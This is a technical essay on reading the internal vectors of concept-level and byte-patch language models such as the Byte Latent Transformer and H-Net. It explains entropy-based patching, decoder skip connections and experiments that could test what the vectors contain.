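Meta's Large Concept Model outputs a predicted SONAR vector and probably also takes it as input for the next sentence. In the ParaScopes experiment, the SONAR vector exists only outside Llama, so deleting it or decoding it badly would not change the paragraph Llama writes.

If a concept model predicts a vector that decodes to Cologne instead of Toronto, the user reads Cologne, and later sentences may build on the mistake. If the ParaScopes map makes the same error, Llama still writes Toronto and only the readout is wrong. However, the map adds a source of error that a concept model doesn't have, because it may fail to extract something that Llama represents clearly.

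Testing dependence also works differently with Llama. In a concept model, a researcher can replace one sentence vector with another and observe the next sentence. Llama doesn't use SONAR vectors, so the researcher would have to find a change in its activations that the map translates into the new vector. Many changes would do this, because the map compresses tens of thousands of numbers into 1,024. Some of these changes could alter the readout without affecting Llama's text.

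## Byte patches: the Byte Latent Transformer and models that learn their own boundaries

Pochinkov and colleagues had to train a map from Llama's activations to SONAR's space, and Llama never used the map's output. A byte-patch model has its own decoder, which works from vectors that the main network has just computed. The text it produces is still not a readout of the patch vector alone, because the decoder also receives the preceding bytes by a route that bypasses the main network.

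### Where entropy places the boundaries

Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, describe a model with up to eight billion parameters that predicts text about as well as a Llama 3 model trained with the same amount of computation. Before its main network runs, a separate language model with 100 million parameters estimates how hard each byte is to predict from up to 512 bytes before it. The measure is entropy,

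H(xᵢ) = −Σᵥ p(xᵢ = v | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) · log₂ p(xᵢ = v | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the 256 possible values v of a byte. Suppose that after "leaves at 9:4" the small model gives "5" a probability of 50%, "0" 25%, and two other digits 12.5% each. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 2 × 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. If the model were certain of the next byte, the entropy would be zero.

The table gives invented entropies for a whole phrase, with ␣ for a space.

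| Byte | l | e | a | v | e | s | ␣ | a | t | ␣ | 9 | : | 4 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.75 |

Pagnoni and colleagues tried two rules for using such entropies to divide text into patches. One starts a new patch at every byte whose entropy exceeds a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 1.5 bits, the phrase becomes "leaves␣", "at␣", "9:", "4" and "0". The other starts a new patch wherever the entropy rises by more than a set amount from one byte to the next. If that amount is 1 bit, "40" stays together, because the entropy falls from the "4" to the "0".

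A patch is therefore a stretch of text that the small model can predict with little uncertainty after the first byte. In one of the paper's examples, the "G" of "George R.R. Martin" forms a patch by itself, and the next patch runs from "e" to the end of the name. The second patch extends that far because the small model predicted the rest of the name with little uncertainty, not because the patch is a unit of meaning.

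The boundaries also depend on the context and the threshold, so the same trained network can process the same sentence in different patches. Repetitive text, such as a series of multiple-choice questions, becomes more predictable as it goes on, so the patches grow longer. To limit this in their largest run, the researchers cleared the small model's context at every new line and used the rule based on rises in entropy. After training, they lowered the threshold from 0.6 to 0.1, which cut the text into more patches and improved the model's scores.

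A reader can inspect all of these entropies and boundaries, but they describe the small model. They depend only on the text, not on what the main network computes. High entropy before the "9" shows that the small model couldn't predict the hour, but the main network might have computed it several patches earlier.

### What the local decoder receives

The model writes text in a loop.

1. A local encoder looks up a vector for each byte and adds vectors for the runs of three to eight bytes that end there. Its transformer layers then let each byte take in information from up to 512 bytes before it, including bytes in earlier patches.
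2. Cross-attention pools the vectors of the bytes in each patch into one patch vector.
3. The global transformer, which does most of the computation, processes the patch vectors and produces an output vector oⱼ for each patch j. This output can draw on every patch up to j.
4. A local decoder uses oⱼ and the byte-level states to write the next patch, one byte at a time.
5. The small model computes the entropy of each coming byte. When it finds a boundary, the encoder pools the finished patch and the global transformer runs again.

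The equations in the paper settle what the decoder receives. It starts from D₀ = h, where h contains the encoder's last-layer states for the bytes so far. Each decoder layer then begins by computing

B = D + Attention(D, o)

where D is the current byte-level state and o stands for the global outputs. The attention term brings in information from the global transformer, but the byte-level state passes through the addition whether or not that term contributes anything useful. The decoder's next-byte probability therefore has the form p(yᵢ₊₁ | h₁ … hᵢ, oⱼ), with two sources of information behind the bar.

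SONAR's decoder also receives more than a vector, since it has the words it has already written. But those words all belong to the sentence it is decoding, so anything specific from earlier sentences has to come through the vector. CALM's decoder, which works on fixed chunks of four tokens, receives only the vector. In the Byte Latent Transformer, a single local layer can reach back 512 bytes, which is usually several sentences of text, or about 114 patches at the average size of 4.5 bytes in the largest entropy-based run.

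Suppose the model has written "The train leaves at 9:40. Passengers for the 9:" and the next patch is "40". The decoder could copy those digits from the first sentence. The global vector might contain the exact time, the fact that a time comes next, or nothing relevant, and the output would be the same. If the model instead had to add a 50-minute journey and write "10:30", the answer would be more likely to come from the global transformer, since the local decoder is a much smaller network, but the emitted bytes wouldn't show that.

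On a test that asks models to spell out a given word, the Byte Latent Transformer scored 99.9% and a Llama 3 model trained on the same data scored 1.1%. This shows that the Byte Latent Transformer as a whole has access to individual letters, but its patch vectors may not contain the spelling, because the word is in the prompt and the local layers could copy its letters.

Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) describe the decoder slightly differently in a later paper, *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*. They say that its initial states come from looking up an embedding for each byte, and don't mention the encoder's outputs. If so, the bypass would start with less-processed information. But the decoder's own attention still connects every byte to earlier ones, so its text has two sources in this version too.

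### What a reader can inspect without new tools

| Part of the model | Available to a reader | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Entropies and boundaries | Directly | What the main network computes |
| Emitted bytes | Directly and exactly | Which of the decoder's inputs they came from |
| Next-byte probabilities | Directly | The same |
| Patch vectors before the global transformer | Known source text, but no decoder | What the pooling kept |
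| Activations inside the global transformer | Only as numbers | Their content |
| Output vectors of the global transformer | Through the local decoder, mixed with byte states | What the vector contributed |

As with SONAR-LLM, a researcher can compare the probabilities of alternative texts without sampling, here by multiplying the probabilities of their bytes.

After the decoder writes a patch, the encoder computes the next patch vector from the emitted bytes, so the global transformer never takes its own output vectors as input. Korbak and colleagues' architectural argument for monitoring written reasoning therefore applies here much as it does to an ordinary token model. As in CALM, though, the global transformer's activations can contain conclusions that the text hasn't stated yet.

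### Writing more bytes from each global vector

In the original design, the decoder stops at each boundary until it receives a new global vector. Kallini and colleagues wanted to run the large network less often, and their measurements also show how far the decoder can get without a new vector.

One of their methods needs no further training. The decoder ignores the patch boundaries and drafts up to 16 bytes from the latest global vector. The full model then predicts the byte at each position in the draft, and the system keeps the drafted bytes up to the first mismatch. In French-to-English translation with a three-billion-parameter model, the system kept 69.9% of the drafted bytes, or about 11 out of 16. The standard model ran its global transformer 308 times for every 512 bytes on this task, so it would normally have used six or seven global vectors to generate those 11 bytes. On HumanEval,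 a set of programming problems, the system kept 88% of the drafted bytes.

So the decoder could often do without the newer vectors. The last vector may already have contained information about several patches ahead, or the decoder may have relied on the preceding bytes. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the decoder always had both the vector and the bytes. The rates may also be higher than they would be for a good translation alone, because every output ran to 512 bytes, which is long for one translated sentence, and the text after the translation was probably easier to predict.

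BLT-D, the paper's main proposal, retrains the model so that the decoder can fill in a whole block of bytes. To generate text, the system places 4, 8 or 16 masked positions after the existing bytes. Each masked position attends to the latest global vector, to all earlier bytes and to the other positions in the block. In the setting used below, the decoder fills in every byte to which it assigns a probability above 70%, then repeats with those bytes in place until the block is complete. If no byte passes the threshold, it fills in the most likely one.

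| Decoder (three-billion-parameter models) | Bytes per run of the global transformer | French to English (BLEU) | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.7 | 40.72 | 22.56% |
| Blocks of 4 | 4 | 38.09 | 18.90% |
| Blocks of 8 | 8 | 37.09 | 15.85% |
| Blocks of 16 | 16 | 34.05 | 9.76% |

The second column comes from the translation task. With blocks of 16, each global vector supports almost ten times as much text as in the standard model. The translation score fell by 16%, and the share of programming problems solved fell by 57%. The drop in programming may be larger because a single wrong character can break a program, while a translation with a slightly different word keeps most of its score.

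The drop overstates how much information the vector fails to hold. The block models have to learn both to predict the next byte and to fill in masked ones, and they did somewhat worse even when they only had to predict the next byte. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 41.15% for the standard model and 37.08% for the version with blocks of 16.

A variant that fills in the whole block in one pass comes closer to testing the vector. Ordinary decoding lets the "0" in "9:40" depend on the "4" just before it, but in a single pass every position in the block is still masked, so each byte has to be predicted from the global vector or from text before the block. Kallini and colleagues checked these drafts against the same model's next-byte predictions. In French-to-English translation, 93.1% of bytes passed this check with blocks of 4, 84.6% with blocks of 8 and 60.3%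 with blocks of 16.

These percentages still don't isolate the vector, because the decoder could attend to all of the earlier text. Hiding that text as well would leave something close to CALM's decoder. The existing decoder would probably do badly because it wasn't trained under those conditions, but a new decoder trained under them would provide a real readout of the vector.

BLT-D's training may also make its global vectors contain more information about the upcoming text. Its loss trains a global vector to help predict up to 16 bytes, whereas the standard model gets a new vector at the next boundary. Training the same probe on both models would be a simple way to test this, but the paper's experiments don't include a probe.

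### How H-Net learns its boundaries

In *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) train the boundary decision together with the rest of the model. (They are not the group that built SentenceLens.) Their model, H-Net, also has an encoder, a main network and a decoder, but no separate entropy model. Instead, a small component called a router compares the encoder's state at each byte with its state at the previous byte.

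Let x̂ₜ be the encoder's state at byte t. Two learned matrices turn the states into vectors qₜ = W_q x̂ₜ and kₜ₋₁ = W_k x̂ₜ₋₁, and the boundary score is

pₜ = ½ · (1 − cos(qₜ, kₜ₋₁))

A boundary falls wherever pₜ is at least 0.5, which happens when the cosine similarity is zero or negative. For example, a similarity of 0.8 gives a pₜ of 0.1, so the chunk continues, while a similarity of −0.6 gives a pₜ of 0.8 and starts a new chunk. Hwang, Wang and Gu chose this design because they expected neighbouring states to differ most where the context or meaning changes.

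H-Net then keeps only the encoder's state at each boundary, whereas the Byte Latent Transformer pools the bytes of each chunk. The encoder runs from left to right, so the kept state can contain information about the boundary byte and the bytes before it, but not about later ones. If the boundary is the space after "leaves", the vector can summarise "leaves" but not the following "at". A coloured diagram of chunks could therefore easily lead a reader to match a vector to the wrong stretch of text.

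An additional loss controls how many boundaries the model draws:

L = N/(N − 1) · [(N − 1)FG + (1 − F)(1 − G)]

F is the fraction of bytes that become boundaries, G is the average score and N is the target number of bytes per chunk. For N = 6, the loss is 1 when F and G are both one sixth, and 1.8 when both are one half. Without this loss, the model might keep nearly every byte or compress the text too much. The boundaries therefore depend on the target chunk size as well as the text. Even with a target of six bytes, the smaller one-stage model settled at 4.8 bytes per chunk, close to the GPT-2 tokenizer's average of 4.6 bytes per token.

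### What the published segmentations show

In Hwang, Wang and Gu's published examples, the one-stage model places most of its boundaries at spaces. The two-stage model, whose main network is itself an H-Net, first marks spaces and the first characters of words. Its second stage merges some of these pieces into longer units, such as "the backbone", "such as" and the list number "(ii)". When the researchers removed spaces from a text, the model often still separated the words, so its boundaries didn't depend only on space characters.

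The H-Net paper lists interpretability among the model's benefits because the model finds coherent units without supervision. That is a fair description of the boundaries, but the examples don't show what the vectors contain, and the units are no larger than short phrases. A reader who knows that "the backbone" forms one chunk knows where the main network does its work, but not what it computes there.

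The comparison with a fixed rule is also a reason for caution about the learned units in English. One version of H-Net cuts the text at spaces and similar characters and otherwise has the same design. Its final results are almost identical to those of the one-stage learned version, although the accompanying discussion calls the learned version stronger. The results are in bits per byte, the average of −log₂ of the probability that a model assigned to each correct byte, so lower is better. Both versions scored 0.755 at the smaller size, and the fixed rule was slightly ahead at the larger size, with 0.726 against 0.728. Cutting the text into blocks of equal length was clearly worse, at 0.780.

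The two-stage model did improve on all of these, with 0.743 at the smaller size. Learned boundaries also helped more in Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words. There the two-stage model needed 0.703 bits per byte, compared with 0.748 for the version with the fixed rule, and its chunks averaged 5.8 bytes, or about two Chinese characters.

### Skip connections as an obstacle to reading

A skip connection carries information around part of a network. H-Net needs one because its main network works on chunks while its decoder has to produce individual bytes. The decoder's input at byte t is

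zₜ = z̃ₜ + Linear(x̂ₜ)

where z̃ₜ comes from the main network and x̂ₜ is the encoder's state at that byte. The first term is the same for every byte from one boundary to the next. Within a chunk, then, all the variation in the decoder's input comes from the skip connection.

Hwang, Wang and Gu intend the encoder to preserve fine detail for the decoder as well as supply compressed vectors to the main network. They normalise the outputs of both networks because the main network's larger numbers would otherwise obscure that detail. Training starts with the skip connection close to zero, and the model learns how much to rely on it.

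Correct spelling, punctuation and copied names in the output are weak evidence about what the main network's chunk vector contains, because the decoder could get them from the encoder's states. This problem occurs twice in the two-stage model. The innermost vectors first pass through a decoder that also receives states from the middle level, and its output then goes to another decoder that also receives states from the byte level.

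H-Net also blends the main network's outputs before the decoder receives them. If ẑₖ is the output for chunk k and Pₖ is its boundary score, the blended vector is

z̄ₖ = Pₖ · ẑₖ + (1 − Pₖ) · z̄ₖ₋₁

If three chunks have scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, the third blended vector is 50% the third output, 30% the second and 20% the first. This smoothing lets the model learn from uncertain boundaries, and training became unstable without it. A researcher who decoded only the third output would miss half of what the decoder received from the main network.

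Like the Byte Latent Transformer, H-Net feeds only the bytes it writes back into the start of the network. The larger one-stage H-Net has four encoder layers, 24 main layers and four decoder layers, so a signal passes through at most 32 layers before the model writes a byte, far fewer than in one step of Meta's two-tower concept model. The obstacle to reading H-Net's intermediate states is that the model mixes two sources, not that it computes for a long time without producing text.

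### Dynamic Large Concept Models

In *Dynamic Large Concept Models*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply learned boundaries to tokens. They argue that ordinary models waste computation on predictable stretches of text and use too little where the meaning changes. Their model groups variable-length runs of tokens into concepts and moves part of its computation from the tokens to the shorter sequence of concepts. These concepts come from the model's own latent representations, not from a frozen sentence encoder as in Meta's Large Concept Model, so there is no reason to expect SONAR's decoder to work on them.

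*Dynamic Large Concept Models* reports an average improvement of 2.69% on 12 tests with about 34% less computation at inference. *ConceptMoE* (2026), which proposes a competing design, objects that the concept model has twice as many parameters as the baseline when the two use equal computation. Some of the gain could come from the extra parameters. Better test scores also don't show what a concept vector contains. A group of tokens need not correspond to a step in an argument, although the subtitle of *Dynamic Large Concept Models* uses the phrase "latent reasoning".

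Later work on learned boundaries gives further reasons not to treat them as marking fixed units of meaning. ConceptMoE decides where to merge tokens by measuring their semantic similarity, much as H-Net's router compares neighbouring bytes, but it also has to meet a target compression ratio. *One Model, Multiple Compute Budgets* (2026) trains a single model for several such ratios, so the model can divide the same sentence in different ways depending on how much computation the user allows.

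The method of controlling the ratio matters too. *Cola2* (2026) argues that an extra loss on the compression rate, which it attributes to Dynamic Large Concept Models, competes with learning good representations. In its comparison, adjusting the rate directly scored 25.0%, compared with 18.4% for the extra loss. Content-based spans also scored 4.4 points higher than random spans and 8.2 points higher than fixed-length ones. This suggests that learned groupings are useful to a model, but it doesn't show that a person could understand them.

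Skip connections will probably be an issue for any model of this type that generates one token at a time. Its decoder has to track which tokens of a concept it has already generated, and the simplest way to allow this is to give it token-level states. The decoder can then use those states for much more than tracking its position.

A discrete set of concepts might be easier to study. ConceptLM, which the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* names as its predecessor, learned a vocabulary of concepts along with the language model and used the concepts it predicted to guide its choice of tokens. A researcher could collect all the passages where the model predicted a particular entry and look for what they have in common. The entry might stand for a topic, a grammatical pattern or nothing that a person would recognise.

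### Estimating what the vector adds

The main experiments on the Byte Latent Transformer, its fast version and H-Net measure prediction, task performance, robustness and speed. They don't include a probe trained on patch vectors or a swap of one patch vector for another, so the evidence about what these vectors contain is indirect.

H-Net's baselines give a rough estimate of how much the hierarchy helps on average. Hwang, Wang and Gu trained two models that process every byte in the same way and have no chunk vectors. With the same computation per byte as H-Net, these models reached 0.859 and 0.845 bits per byte, compared with 0.755 for the one-stage H-Net. The difference is about 0.1 bits per byte, or about half a bit for a 4.8-byte chunk. A model that has only the bytes can therefore capture most of the predictability of ordinary text.

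Removing the chunk vectors from H-Net itself would worsen its predictions by more than half a bit, because its outer networks are much smaller than those baselines. The half bit is also an average. A vector might supply several bits when the model writes a calculated time and almost none for the rest of the sentence.

A direct measurement would compare the probability of each byte with the real vector o and with an average vector ō, while the byte-level states stay the same:

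gainᵢ = log₂ p(yᵢ | h, o) − log₂ p(yᵢ | h, ō)

Suppose the model writes "10:30" as the arrival time. If the gain is 4 bits for the "1" and zero for the colon, the vector made the correct first digit 16 times as likely and did not change the probability of the colon. The tests on FLaRe showed that an average vector is a better control than no vector.

The gain measures how much a vector contributes to a byte, but not what else the vector contains. To find that out, a researcher could freeze the model and train a new decoder to predict the next 16 bytes in a single pass from the global output vector alone. A second decoder, trained on patch vectors from before the global transformer, would show how much the transformer had added. A small language model given only the preceding text, the baseline missing from ParaScopes, would show how many of the bytes could be guessed without the vector.

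### Borrowing a vocabulary from a token model

One version of the Byte Latent Transformer may take less work to read out. Pagnoni and colleagues replaced the global transformer with the internal layers of Llama 3.1 and trained the combined model, using a tenth of the local networks' learning rate for those layers. It scored 63.7% on MMLU, compared with 25.2% for a Byte Latent Transformer trained from scratch on the same training budget and 66.3% for the original Llama 3.1.

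Much of what Llama had learned evidently survived the change from tokens to patches. Its activations may also have stayed close enough to their old form for Llama's output layer to work on them. The researchers had discarded that layer, but someone could reattach it and list the most probable tokens for each global activation, as the logit lens does for ordinary models. They could first check whether the listed tokens begin with the bytes that the model generates next. The match can't be exact, because patches and tokens end in different places.

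*KazByte* (Akylzhanov, 2026) proposes a design that could make this easier. It would pass byte patches to Qwen2.5-7B, a token model, through small trained adapters, with Qwen frozen at first. An optional loss would pull Qwen's hidden states for the patches towards the states it computes for the same text in ordinary tokens. If that worked, tools built for reading Qwen's activations might also work on the patches. The paper includes a plan for testing the design but no results yet.

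### Swapping a vector that the bytes can't replace

Swapping one patch vector for another would test whether the output depends on the vector's content, but the byte path makes the result hard to interpret. If the decoder can read "9:40" in the nearby text, it may write the right time whatever vector it receives. In the 2024 version of the Byte Latent Transformer, a researcher can prevent this by putting the time far enough away in the text.

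Each local layer attends back 512 bytes. The best configuration in one of Pagnoni and colleagues' ablations had one encoder layer and nine decoder layers, so information could travel at most 10 × 512 = 5,120 bytes through the byte path. The average context in the largest training runs was about 16,000 bytes, which is long enough for the following test.

1. Write a long text that says near the beginning that the train leaves at 9:40. More than 5,120 bytes later, ask when it arrives after a 50-minute journey.
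2. Make a twin of the text in which the train leaves at 8:05.
3. Run the model on both texts up to the start of the answer, and save the global vector from which the decoder would write the first byte.
4. Put the twin's vector into the original run and look at that byte.

The original answer is 10:30 and the twin's is 8:55, so a change in the first byte from "1" to "8" would show that the vector determined the hour. The test should cover only the bytes the decoder writes from the swapped vector, because the global transformer will run again at the next boundary with the original text in its context. Swapping in vectors from an unrelated text would show how often any disturbance changes the first byte.

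If the answer still begins with "1", the vector may still contain the time. The decoder could instead be getting the time by attending to its own states at earlier bytes, which have already taken in information from earlier global vectors. Repeating the test with all the global vectors from the last 5,120 bytes swapped would prevent this.

Distance doesn't help with the other models. In the fast version, the decoder can attend to all earlier bytes. H-Net's encoder and decoder mostly use Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward without a fixed limit. But H-Net's decoder input is the sum of the main network's vector and a skip connection, and a researcher can swap either one and leave the other in place. If the written time changed only when the skip connection was swapped, the main network's vector would not have been the source of the time.

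All of these swaps test what the local decoder uses. In the Byte Latent Transformer, the global transformer does not take its own output vectors as input, so swapping one can affect its later computation only by changing the emitted bytes. To test whether the global transformer relies on a patch's content, a researcher would have to swap its activations in a middle layer at the patches where the departure time appears. If the answer changed to 8:55, later computation would have used the time stored there.
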